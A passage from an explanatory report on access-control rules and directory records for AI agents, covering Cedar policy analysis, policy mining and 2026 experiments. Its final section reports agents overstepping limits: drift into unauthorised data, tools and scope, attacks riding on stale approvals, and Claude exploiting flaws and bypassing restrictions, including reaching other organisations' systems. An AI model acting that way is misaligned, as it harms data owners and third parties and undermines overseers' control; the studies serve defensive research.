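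A schema lists the kinds of accounts and resources, their fields and the actions that apply to them. It also prevents some false alarms. Suppose a rule applies only if Team A belongs to Team B and Team B belongs to Team A. A real directory of this kind has no such loops, but a solver without that constraint would construct one and report that the rule can apply. A general ban on loops would make some questions undecidable. Cedar instead rules out loops only among the accounts, teams and resources mentioned in the rules under analysis, which is enough to prevent these false alarms.

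Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on three sample applications, modelled on Google Drive, GitHub and a shared to-do list. In each, they split rules covering several actions into one rule per action, then checked whether access had stayed the same. Median times for translating and solving were about 45 to 120 milliseconds for correct rewrites and about 55 to 134 milliseconds for rewrites that introduced an error. That is fast enough to check every edit to a small policy, but three examples can't show how the time grows for an organisation with thousands of rules.

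The errors in that experiment came from the schema. The original rule covered the action "write" and any action the schema places under it, while the rewritten rule covered only "write". The two rules were equivalent until Cutler and colleagues added an action under "write". A proof about rules can therefore become outdated when somebody edits the schema, even if the rules stay the same.

During Cedar's development, random tests that compared the working program with a formal model found nearly two dozen bugs, and attempts to prove properties of the model revealed several more. These counts don't measure how many mistakes the analysis finds in customers' policies.

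Cedar's designers deliberately left out null. If a field is missing, reading it causes an error, and Cedar ignores the rule that caused it, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. For a rule that permits access, this is safe. For a rule that forbids access, it can be dangerous. Suppose the insurer permits all members to read the identity documents and uses a second rule to forbid agents. What happens when the claims agent's employeeType is missing depends on how the insurer writes the prohibition:

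| Condition on the prohibition | Does Cedar's validator accept it? | Result when employeeType is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `when { principal.employeeType == "Agent" }` | No, if the schema calls the field optional | Cedar ignores the rule, and the agent gets in |
| `when { principal has employeeType && principal.employeeType == "Agent" }` | Yes | The rule doesn't apply, and the agent gets in |
| `unless { principal has employeeType && principal.employeeType != "Agent" }` | Yes | The rule applies, and the agent stays out |

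The validator compares rules with the schema. It rejects the first version because the rule reads an optional field without checking that it exists. Adding the check in the most obvious way produces the second version, which causes no error but still admits the agent. The third version fixes this security problem, although the employee type "AI Agent" would still get through. To block that too, the author would have to list the employee types that may enter instead of the one that may not.

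The validator's guarantee applies only if the records match the schema. If the schema requires an employeeType for every account and the synchronisation job omits it from one, the first version passes validation but can still cause an error.

### Checking rules for agents

AWS uses Cedar in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for controlling agents that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools refuses any call that no rule permits, and the language model can't change the gateway's decisions. The service also omits tools from the list it gives an agent if the rules would always refuse calls to them.

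Suppose the insurer uses this service and writes, in plain English, "Accounts in Payments may read the ledger." A language model translates the sentence into Cedar. The service builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and checks that the rule uses tools and parameters that exist. Then a solver checks whether the rule allows everything, allows nothing or contains impossible conditions. AWS says feeding the results back to the language model makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

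When the insurer attaches the rule to a gateway, the service analyses all the rules together. It would find, for example, that a prohibition on refunds under $500 cancels a permission for refunds under $100. If it finds such a problem, it blocks the attachment and reports the reason.

The ledger rule passes all these checks because it refers to a real tool and is neither impossible nor always true. None of these checks involves the claims agent's record.

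The service uses the record only when the agent tries to open the ledger. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, it takes the caller's identity and attributes from the access token and the details of the request from the tool call. If the token lists the department as Payments, the rule matches and the gateway lets the agent open the ledger. The gateway doesn't check whether the agent works in Payments, or whether its department has changed since it received the token.

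AWS points out that the language model chooses the amounts and other details in the tool call but can't invent or alter an attribute in the token. This is an advantage unless the agent can edit its own department in the directory.

The insurer can't use Cedar's analysis on rules that depend on what an agent did earlier. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that supports such rules and can, for example, require an earlier approval or limit a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because its rules about past events don't work with Cedar's analysis tools.

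Those rules also have mistakes of their own. In AWS's example, an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time under a limit of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet. A version that differs by one word adds up requested transfers instead and refuses the third.

A limit on activity can also cover less than its author expects. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. If the insurer limits its agent to 200 claims files a day, an agent that can start a second session could read another 200.

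The solver checks whether a rule makes sense, but the insurer also wants to know whether it says what somebody intended. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS leaves that judgment to the person responsible for the original document. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to make the judgment easier by breaking it into small parts. Their system splits a written policy into single requirements and translates each one, and a person or a language model approves each translation. From the approved parts, the system calculates floors, which are requests that the final policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks it:

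$$\text{floor} \subseteq \text{requests allowed by the policy} \subseteq \text{ceiling}$$

For the insurer, a floor might require that the claims agent can read claims files, and a ceiling might forbid any agent from reading the ledger. The rule "department = Payments" would then violate the ceiling, with an agent in Payments as the counterexample. The system would prompt the model to tighten the rule but would not let the model change the ceiling.

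Vatsa and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps on 100 tasks with fixed floors and ceilings. A model that received only the description and the schema satisfied the checks in 85 tasks. It satisfied them in 94 when it could make repeated attempts using the solver's ordinary messages, and in all 100 when it received AutoCedar's fuller feedback.

They also tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, for each of which they had independently prepared a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar completed 197 policies, so 19 of them, almost 10 per cent, were wrong despite passing every check against the system's own floors and ceilings. The solver worked correctly in those cases, but the floors and ceilings didn't capture what the requirement meant.

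This experiment supplied the correct schema, but choosing a schema can introduce further errors. In another example from Vatsa and colleagues, a rule is meant to let a band's members download its new album. The rule can select the right people if the schema records who belongs to which band, but if the schema only gives each user a "band member" role, members of any band can download the album. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, because all the checks use the same schema. An insurer with two subsidiaries could make the same mistake by treating both companies' claims departments as "Claims".

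### Possible records and current records

An analyst can let the solver try every record that the schema allows or give it only the records in the current directory. The first approach finds problems before they occur, but it also reports access that nobody has. If each of the insurer's 20 departments has its own group, the solver will report that an agent could join any of them, even though the only agent is in Claims.

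The insurer can replace some of these warnings with proofs by changing the rules. If it adds Fernando's condition to the ledger rule, requiring that the account have no agent blueprint, the solver returns `unsat` for agents regardless of department, so no mistake in the department field can let an agent into the ledger through that rule. The proof still assumes that every agent's account has a blueprint identifier, which Entra fills in automatically.

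If the solver is given today's records, every attribute is known and it only has to evaluate the rules. It reports that the claims agent can't open the ledger, which is correct until a clerk changes the agent's department. A useful compromise is to fix the fields that rarely change and let the solver vary those that clerks or agents can edit. For the claims agent, this would show that a single edit to its department would let it open the ledger.

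The two approaches catch different errors:

| Error | Every record the schema allows | Today's records |
|---|---|---|
| Department is wrongly Payments | Finds that an agent in Payments could open the ledger | Finds that this agent can open it, but not that the department is wrong |
| employeeType is blank | Finds the resulting access if the translation allows blanks | Finds it only while the field is blank |
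| Department is still Claims after the agent has moved | Finds access that looks correct | Finds access that looks correct |
| "Agent" has become "Digital worker" | Finds the resulting access if the question identifies agents in another way | Finds it after the change, on the same condition |
| "userType = Member" now includes agents | Finds it if the schema includes agents' accounts | Finds it once an agent has such an account |
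| The directory has paused a group | Misses it, because the formula assumes up-to-date membership | Misses it unless the analyst also supplies the group's stored members |

Neither approach can establish whether "Payments" is true of this agent. The solver can find that the agent has access to the ledger, and that this conflicts with the agent's intended reach if the insurer has written that down. But if the agent moved from Claims to Complaints and nobody updated its record or its intended reach, the solver finds no conflict. Zhou and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that systems that turn agents' restrictions into explicit rules depend on a faithful translation and on the accuracy of the facts the rules test.

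The tool builders address this by restricting what a record can contain. A schema can require a field to exist, and separate types for people and agents let a rule admit only people, regardless of the department listed for an agent. An analyst can also give the solver a list of allowed values. If employeeType can only be "Employee", "Contractor" or "Agent", the solver no longer returns "AI Agent" as a counterexample.

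These restrictions help only if the directory enforces them too. Otherwise, the solver proves something about records that follow the list while a clerk can still type "AI Agent". Even an enforced list leaves a counterexample, because someone could choose "Employee" for an agent. The analyst can remove it by adding the condition that every agent's employeeType is "Agent":

$$\text{isAgent} \;\rightarrow\; \text{employeeType} = \text{"Agent"}$$

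The solver then returns `unsat`, but only because the analyst has added the assumption that the record is right. Writing the condition down is still useful because the insurer can test it against the directory. The insurer could check every night that each account with a blueprint identifier has "Agent" as its employeeType, and stop relying on the proof about the identity documents whenever an account fails this check.

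## Policy-mining experiments with deliberate errors in the data

A solver can't check whether "Payments" is true of the claims agent, because it only works out what follows from the rules and records. A policy-mining program works in the opposite direction, inferring rules from the existing permissions and records and reporting the permissions that no good rule explains. Researchers can measure how well this works by planting known errors in clean data and counting how many the program reports.

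### Rules as a short description of who has what

Mining is a form of compression. If 100 claims handlers each hold the same 30 permissions, a full list has 3,000 entries. A single role needs only 130 links, 100 from the handlers to the role and 30 from the role to the permissions. Role mining looks for a small set of roles that reproduces the whole list. In the notation of *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024), an exact solution satisfies

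$$\mathbf{UPA} = \mathbf{UA} \wedge \mathbf{PA}$$

UPA is the table of each account's permissions, UA assigns accounts to roles, and PA assigns permissions to roles. Finding an exact solution with a limited number of roles is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Attribute-rule mining looks for rules such as "department = Claims" instead of roles. Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm for it. The input is a list of permissions together with the attributes of the accounts and resources, and the rules must grant exactly the permissions on the list. A separate rule for each permission, naming the account and the resource, would always do this, but the result would be as long as the original list. Xu and Stoller therefore require rules that name individual accounts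 or resources only when nothing else works, and that have the lowest weighted structural complexity (WSC). For a rule $\rho$ with account conditions $e_u$, resource conditions $e_r$, operations $O$ and constraints $c$, this is

$$\text{WSC}(\rho) = w_1\,\text{WSC}(e_u) + w_2\,\text{WSC}(e_r) + w_3\,|O| + w_4\,|c|$$

The complexity of a condition is the number of values it lists. A constraint compares an attribute of the account with an attribute of the resource, as in "the account's department equals the file's department". The complexity of a policy is the sum of the complexities of its rules. Xu and Stoller set all the weights to 1 in their experiments.

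Finding the simplest rules is NP-hard too. Xu and Stoller prove this by turning a role-mining problem into a rule-mining problem in which the only attributes are the names of the accounts and resources. Each rule then lists some accounts and permissions, as a role does, and its complexity is the number of links the role would need. A fast method for finding the simplest rules would therefore also solve role mining, which researchers already knew to be NP-hard. Xu and Stoller instead use shortcuts that usually find short rules but don't guarantee the shortest.

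### A worked example with five accounts

Suppose the insurer grants access by hand, and its list looks like this:

| Account | department | employeeType | Claims folder | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Claims | Employee | Read | |
| Ben | Claims | Employee | Read | Read |
| Claims agent | Claims | Agent | Read | |
| Dina | Payments | Employee | | Read |
| Emil | Payments | Employee | | Read |

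Ben used to work in Payments, and nobody removed his access to the ledger when he moved. The resources also have departments, Claims for the folder and Payments for the ledger. None of the five accounts can read a third resource, the audit archive, whose department is Audit.

The list contains six permissions. Six rules that each name one account, one resource and one operation would have a total complexity of 18.

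The algorithm starts from a permission that no rule covers yet, such as Ana's access to the claims folder. It finds that Ana's department matches the folder's department, then collects the other accounts with the same match and the same permission, which are Ben and the agent. From these accounts, it drafts a rule that lets accounts whose department is Claims and whose employeeType is Employee or Agent read resources whose department is Claims.

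Next the algorithm tries to generalise the draft by replacing the two department conditions with the constraint "account's department = resource's department". The new rule also covers Dina's and Emil's access to the ledger. The algorithm accepts the rule because every permission it grants is on the list. It then deletes the employeeType condition, which no longer excludes anybody. The finished rule has a complexity of 2 (one operation and one constraint) and covers five of the six permissions.

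Only Ben's access to the ledger remains. Ben and Ana have the same department and employeeType, so any rule that covers Ben's access without giving it to Ana has to name Ben. This rule has a complexity of 3 and covers one permission.

To find errors, the algorithm scores each rule by dividing the number of permissions the rule newly covers by the rule's complexity. The general rule scores 5/2 = 2.5 and Ben's rule scores 1/3. An analyst sets a threshold, $\tau$, and the program reports permissions covered only by rules that score $\tau$ or less. With $\tau = 1$, it reports Ben's access to the ledger as a suspected over-assignment. Xu and Stoller expect this to work because over-assignments often remain after someone changes jobs, and the person's current attributes can't explain them concisely.

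The program can also look for under-assignments, which are permissions that an account should have but lacks. If Emil's access to the ledger were missing, the general rule would grant five permissions, one of which is not on the list. The program can accept such a rule if the unlisted share is at most a second threshold, $\alpha$, and report the missing permission. In this table the share is 20 per cent, but in a department of 50 people one missing permission would be 2 per cent.

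The preference for short rules is a disadvantage for an organisation that later adds agents. If somebody had mined the insurer's list before the claims agent had an account, all the accounts would have belonged to employees, and the algorithm would have deleted the condition "employeeType = Employee" as unnecessary. Any agent later assigned to the department Payments could then read the ledger. Xu and Stoller recognise that a mined rule may be too broad for new accounts, and they let the analyst mark attributes that the algorithm must not remove, but the analyst would have to think of marking employeeType before any agent exists.

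### Planted permission errors

Xu and Stoller wrote small sample policies for a university, a hospital and a project-management system, because they knew of no suitable public policies from real organisations. They also generated artificial policies with 20 rules each. From each policy they produced a correct permission list, then added five wrong permissions (over-assignments) for every right one they removed (an under-assignment), a ratio taken from earlier work by Molloy and colleagues. At the highest error level, 12 per cent, a list of 1,000 permissions would gain 100 wrong ones and lose 20 right ones.

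They scored the program by comparing the set of planted errors, $A$, with the set of reported errors, $B$, using Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the program reports 100 errors and 97 of them are among the 100 planted ones, the score is 97/103, or about 0.94.

| Policies | Over-assignments | Under-assignments |
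|---|---|---|
| University, project management | 0.94 or higher | 0.93 or higher |
| Hospital, artificial policies | 0.94 or higher | 0.63 or higher |

Each score is an average over ten policies. A score of 0.63 could mean that the program found 77 of 100 errors and raised 23 false alarms, or that it found 63 and raised none. Missing permissions are harder to find than extra ones (over-assignments) because they can change which rules the algorithm infers, whereas few good rules cover an extra permission by chance. Over-assignments matter more for security, and the program did well on them. The rules it inferred were also close to the originals, and the permissions they granted had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.98 with the correct list, even at the 12 per cent error level.

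These scores are probably better than an insurer would get. For each error level, Xu and Stoller tried many values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ and kept those that best matched the planted errors. They did this to imitate an experienced administrator, but an administrator doesn't have a list of the errors to tune against. It is unclear how much this matters for over-assignments. In a separate test on artificial policies with 6 per cent errors, the program raised no false alarms about over-assignments when $\alpha$ was at least 0.02, whatever the value of $\tau$. A badly chosen $\tau$ would then make the program miss errors, but it wouldn't give administrators false alarms to check.

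The planted errors were also scattered at random, while real ones can come in groups. If the whole claims team had once helped with payments and kept its access to the ledger, all five accounts in the example could read it. The rule "anyone may read the ledger" would then have a complexity of 2, cover five permissions and score 2.5, and the program would treat three leftover permissions as policy.

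An alternative is to clean the permission table before looking for roles. Molloy, Li and colleagues (2010) approximate the table with a simpler one built from a few underlying patterns, and treat entries that don't fit as likely errors. They found that cleaning the table first gave roles closer to those from error-free data than mining the noisy table directly did, and that using attributes could improve the accuracy further.

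Automatically cleaning the data can itself change who has access. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* describes two versions of the role-mining problem. In one, the new roles may only add permissions, and in the other they may only remove them. The add-only version lets everybody keep working but can make a stray permission part of a role. For agents, an insurer would probably want the remove-only version, since it can't give an agent new permissions.

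### Wrong and unknown attributes

Xu and Stoller repeated the experiment with errors in the attributes as well. Of every seven errors, five were over-assignments, one was an under-assignment and one was a permission discrepancy caused by a wrong or missing attribute. They report similar results, with slightly lower similarity scores.

The overall score is a limited measure of how well attribute errors were detected, because they made up only a seventh of all errors. A program that missed every attribute error but found all the others and raised no false alarms would still score 6/7, or about 0.86, overall. Xu and Stoller don't give a separate detection rate for attribute errors.

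Their program also doesn't identify which kind of error it has found. Suppose a clerk mistakenly changes Dina's department to Claims but doesn't change her permissions. The program may report that she shouldn't have access to the ledger and should have access to the claims folder, when in fact her permissions are right and her department is wrong. An analyst who accepts the report without checking the record would take away access that Dina needs and give her access that she doesn't need. Xu and Stoller leave it to the analyst to decide whether each finding is a wrong permission, a wrong attribute or a false alarm.

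A later version, in Xu and Stoller's *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2018), has the same limitation. It infers rules from records of what people did, for organisations that have no usable permission list. A log shows only the permissions that somebody used, so the rules have to extend to some that nobody used. With error-free logs that showed 60 per cent of the permissions, the mined policies had an average similarity of 0.95 to the correct ones. Xu and Stoller describe a test with wrong permissions and wrong attributes, but report no results from it and list noisy logs as future work.

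To find errors in logs, they suggest also looking at how often people use a permission, since a rarely used one is more likely to be a mistake. That could work badly for agents. If the claims agent is wrongly given access to the ledger and checks it for every letter it drafts, that permission may soon be among the most used in the company.

Bui and Stoller (2020), in *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values*, studied missing values separately. Their program, like PTaCL, evaluates each test as true, false or unknown. The rules it infers grant access only if the overall result is true.

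The researchers hid an average of 3, 6 or 8 per cent of the values in eight sample datasets and compared the inferred rules with the originals. On six of the datasets, the rules were at least 99 per cent similar in wording and structure. On the two largest policies, both based on real companies' requirements, the similarity ranged from 91 to 96 per cent, compared with 92 and 98 per cent when no values were missing. In every case, the inferred rules granted exactly the permissions on the list.

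So a moderate number of missing values does little harm to policy mining. But the program knew which values were missing, and Bui and Stoller point out that unmarked wrong values are a different problem. They also never hid a few required fields, such as the student a transcript belongs to, and hid some other important fields less often. An insurer whose missing values are mostly in the department field might get worse results.

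### Language models as policy miners

In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could replace specialised policy-mining algorithms. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT lists of accounts and resources, with their attributes and the access decision for each pair, and asked for a short set of rules. On tables of 15 accounts by 15 resources, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect, while ChatGPT did poorly on three of five tables.

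The Gemini models became unreliable on larger tables. At each size up to 2,000 cells, at least one combination of model and prompt came close to the correct policy, but it wasn't always the same one, so a user who didn't already know the correct policy couldn't have told which result to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step instructions was almost perfect with 1,000 cells, but with 1,500, about 71 per cent of the permissions its rules granted were wrong.

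A high share of correct decisions can hide such failures. About 90 per cent of the cells in the larger tables were refusals, so a policy that refused everything would have been right in about 90 per cent of cases. With 5,000 cells, the rules from Gemini 2.5 Flash were right in 89 per cent of cases but granted only 15 per cent of the legitimate permissions.

In the experiments on small tables, More and Sural also reran a prompt if the first result was clearly bad and kept the better of the two. They needed the correct answers to choose the better result, so those scores are somewhat inflated. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better, especially if they could write and run a mining program instead of inferring the rules from a prompt. More and Sural planted no errors in the data, so their results don't show whether a language model can find a wrong permission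 or a wrong department.

### Looking for errors in working organisations

In a real organisation, nobody has a complete list of the errors. Researchers can show each finding to an administrator and count the false alarms, but they can't easily count the errors that the program missed. Detection rates from real systems are therefore harder to interpret than those from planted errors.

In *Baaz*, Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg describe a system that monitors permission changes, alerts administrators to possible problems and recommends corrections. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) explains how it works. Baaz first summarises two datasets, the permissions under examination and a reference dataset that puts people into groups. It then compares them on the assumption that members of a group should have the same access and that people outside the group should not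 have it. For the insurer, the reference dataset could be the departments' staff lists. Baaz would flag Ben because he can read the ledger but is not on the Payments list. Finally, Baaz uses the permissions alone to look for accounts whose permissions almost match those of others.

The later paper *Understanding policy intent and misconfigurations from implementations* (Naldurg, Bhagwan and Das, 2011) also groups users with similar permissions and uses statistical tests to find the outliers. Such comparisons need enough similar accounts. An insurer with a single claims agent can compare it only with people, whose jobs differ from the agent's. Even with 20 claims agents made from one blueprint, the comparison would miss an excessive permission that all 20 inherited, because none of them would be an outlier.

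Bauer, Garriss and Reiter look for access that people lack in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*. They search the history of accesses for patterns such as "people who use A and B also use C". Someone who uses A and B but has no permission for C may need it, so the system proposes granting it before the person is refused, and an administrator must approve the change. This could help if a misspelled department cuts the claims agent off from its files. It would not reveal that the agent can read the ledger, and it might suggest giving the agent access to whatever its human colleagues use.

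Das and colleagues don't claim to find every error. In a passage quoted in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025), they explain that most of the organisations where they deployed Baaz had no defined policy to compare with, and that many permissions came from one-off requests. An unusual permission may therefore be a deliberate exception. The 2025 paper takes a complementary approach, looking for changes in how a system behaves instead of comparing the permissions of similar users.

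### When the attributes generate the permissions

Most of these methods detect errors as mismatches between two sources of information. In the five-account example, one person granted the permissions and another filled in the departments, so a mistake by either would usually mean that the two didn't match. If the permissions are computed from the attributes, comparing the two can't reveal that an attribute is wrong. None of the papers states this, but it follows from how the methods work.

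Let $P$ be the set of permissions that accounts hold, and let $r(a)$ be the set that the rules $r$ grant when applied to the recorded attributes $a$. Even a miner that infers the right rules can only report the differences between the two sets:

$$D = P \,\triangle\, r(a)$$

The symbol $\triangle$ stands for the elements in exactly one of two sets. If administrators grant permissions by hand, a wrong attribute changes $r(a)$ but not $P$, and the difference appears in $D$. With dynamic groups, the directory sets $P = r(a)$, so $D$ is empty whatever the records contain. The harmful difference is between $r(a)$ and $r(a^*)$, where $a^*$ stands for the true attributes, which the data doesn't include.

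Suppose the insurer removes Ben's old access and a clerk then mistakenly changes the agent's department to Payments. If the insurer still grants access by hand, the agent keeps the claims folder and doesn't get the ledger, which a miner can flag as unusual for an account in Payments. If the insurer uses dynamic groups, the agent loses the folder and gains the ledger. The rule "account's department = resource's department" still covers all five permissions, with the same complexity of 2 and score of 2.5, so the miner doesn't flag anything.

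The test that Xu and Stoller designed for their log-based program has the same problem. It changes some attributes, generates the log by applying the rules to the changed attributes, and gives the program both the log and the changed attributes, so a wrong department would produce log entries that fit the rules perfectly. Their earlier experiment started from a permission list built from correct attributes, so its results don't carry over to an organisation that uses dynamic groups.

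Some disagreements remain even with dynamic groups. Permissions that administrators give directly or through assigned groups still come from a separate decision. A comparison could also reveal a frozen MemberOf group, because a group that the directory has stopped updating can differ from its rule. The attributes may also contradict one another. If the agent's department is Payments but its manager and cost centre belong to Claims, one of the fields is probably wrong. Comparing the fields helps only if they have separate sources. If a synchronisation job matches the agent to someone else's personnel entry, all three fields will be wrong but still agree.

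To find the other errors, the insurer needs a record that does not come from the current attributes. It could use a list of the permissions that a responsible person approved, a log of what the agent has done, or an earlier snapshot of its permissions. They catch different errors:

| Error in the agent's record | Approved permissions | Usage log | Earlier snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes the department to Payments | Shows that nobody approved the ledger | Shows new activity if the agent opens the ledger | Shows the change, but not whether it is right |
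| The department has been wrong since the account was created | Shows that nobody approved the ledger | Has no earlier, correct activity to compare with | Contains the same error |
| The department is still Claims after the agent has moved | Shows the error only if someone updated the approval | May show that the agent no longer opens claims files | Shows no change |

The approved permissions are the most useful of the three because they directly record what the agent is meant to access. But they can become a copy of the directory too. If a review form lists the agent's current permissions and a busy manager approves them all, the insurer's list of approvals will include the ledger, and the next comparison will show no discrepancy.

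It is hard to say how well any of these records would work in practice, because nobody seems to have planted attribute errors in a directory with dynamic groups and measured how many each record reveals. The mining experiments don't show this either, since most used small or artificial policies and none included an AI agent's account. The hospital policy has users called agents, but they are people such as a patient's spouse.

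## Experiments on agents with excessive or outdated authority

Suppose a clerk's mistake gives the insurer's claims agent access to the payment ledger. An employee with the same access might never look at the ledger, but the agent might open it while drafting its next letter if a payment date seemed useful. Several experiments from 2026 examine what agents do with access that goes beyond their task, although none of them started from a wrong directory record.

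The worry about wrong records combines three claims: agents receive excess permissions, agents use them, and attribute errors are the cause. Write $W$ for "an attribute in the agent's record is wrong" and $U$ for "the agent uses access it should not have", and keep $E$ for having that access. Then

$$P(W, E, U) = P(W)\,P(E \mid W)\,P(U \mid W, E)$$

The experiments provide evidence on whether agents use excess access. But the agents didn't get that access through wrong records, so the results are closer to $P(U \mid E)$, the probability that an agent uses excess access it has, than to $P(U \mid W, E)$, the probability that it does so when the access came from a wrong record.

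### Going further than the task requires

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that exceed their authority while trying to help, without an attacker or anyone else telling them to. They distinguish four types of drift:

| Type | What the agent does | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information that the task doesn't authorise | Searches other claimants' files while drafting a letter |
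| Tool | Uses a tool outside those permitted | Calls the payment system to check a date |
| Scope | Does more than the user asked | Drafts the letter and also reopens the claim |
| Time | Carries on after it should have stopped | Keeps checking the claim after finishing the letter |

Each of the 648 simulated tasks can be completed adequately within the agent's authority, but also offers a tempting shortcut that exceeds it. For example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's record. The agent can write the email from that record, or it can also search private customer history and a manager's mailbox without authorisation. The results of permitted steps contain details that make the unauthorised step look natural, but no instructions to take it.

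In some tasks the instructions explicitly forbid the shortcut, while in others the limit is a professional norm, such as reading no more personal data than the job needs. The overall rates therefore combine disobedience with poor judgement about unstated limits.

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. These six show the range:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
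|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted most. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also completed few tasks. Ministral-3-14B completed more tasks without drifting than any other model in the study, although several others completed more tasks overall. Reading too much data was the most common type of drift for every model, and it is also the type that would matter if a typing mistake gave an agent access to the ledger.

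The rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to cause drift. Their automatic check accepted a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, which were split between two models. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the highest rate in the study, and its role in selecting the tasks may help explain why. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use.

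Drifting was usually avoidable, since in 86 per cent of the tasks analysed at least one run completed the job within the agent's authority. However, a person who reviewed 20 of the tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent of them, so some agents may have had no good alternative.

Repeating a task seldom changed the outcome. For the three models that drifted in more than half their runs, a task that led to drift at least once did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of its runs on average. Making Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting reduced its drift rate from 61 to 8 per cent. But the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent, so much of the apparent improvement came from the agent getting less done.

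### Approvals that outlast their context

An agent's authority can also become excessive when circumstances change. Many coding agents ask the user before taking certain actions. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed eight such agents in production use and found that four store approvals as rules that can permit later actions.

Those rules permit far more in some agents than in others. In one agent, the approvals from a single ordinary task covered every later action in the test that would otherwise have needed a new approval. In another, approvals covered 12 per cent of such actions after one task and 84 per cent after 64. In the other two, they covered only 11 or 12 per cent after 64 tasks.

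To find out what difference leftover approvals make, Zhang and colleagues simulated 508 attacks on agents running six language models. An attack succeeds if the model attempts the harmful action, the software lets it through without asking, and the action has the intended effect:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{no new approval} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{no new approval})$$

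For GPT-4.1 after 64 ordinary tasks, this gives a success rate of $0.408 \times 0.995 \times 0.687 \approx 0.279$, or about 28 per cent. Without any earlier approvals the rate was zero, because the software always stopped to ask. The rate rose mainly because the old approvals removed this check. The model attempted the harmful action almost as often at the start (37 per cent of cases) as after 64 tasks (41 per cent).

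Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a harmful action in only one of the 508 cases, regardless of the number of earlier approvals, and no attack on it succeeded. An agent can hold a lot of excess authority and almost never use it. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one set of attacks, and an insurer that relies on it is relying on the model's behaviour rather than on access control.

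Narrower approvals reduced the success rate of attacks. For the four models most affected, the rate was 11 to 35 per cent when an approval covered a whole tool and 1 to 4 per cent when it covered only one exact resource. Approvals that ended with the task reduced the rate to zero, but they require the user to approve recurring actions again. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals, which would bring the problem back.

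Zhang and colleagues also tested three of the production agents with their real approval systems. Across 55 cases, leftover approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

Users had really given these approvals, and the software had recorded them correctly, so no attribute was wrong. The closest equivalent at the insurer is the agent that moves from claims to complaints while its department attribute is still Claims. In both cases, something that was once right continues to grant access. An authority ceiling would limit the damage but would not end the outdated permission. Research has paid less attention to this side of the problem. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how to govern or revoke it.

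### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of actions by its Claude models that went beyond simulations. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed both a restriction on data and limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

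Only the case of the form resembles that of the insurer's ledger, because Claude was able to submit the form but should not have. In the other categories, Claude got past an existing limit or protection. Correct attributes and well-written rules would not necessarily have prevented those actions. The cases are selected examples, so they don't show how often such actions occur.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the closest real parallel to a mistaken grant. In four incidents, Claude was taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Claude used this unintended connection to gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The error was in the configuration of the test environment,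 however, rather than in a field of an account's record.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Most of those transcripts probably involved no mistaken access, so dividing the four cases by the total would not give a useful rate.

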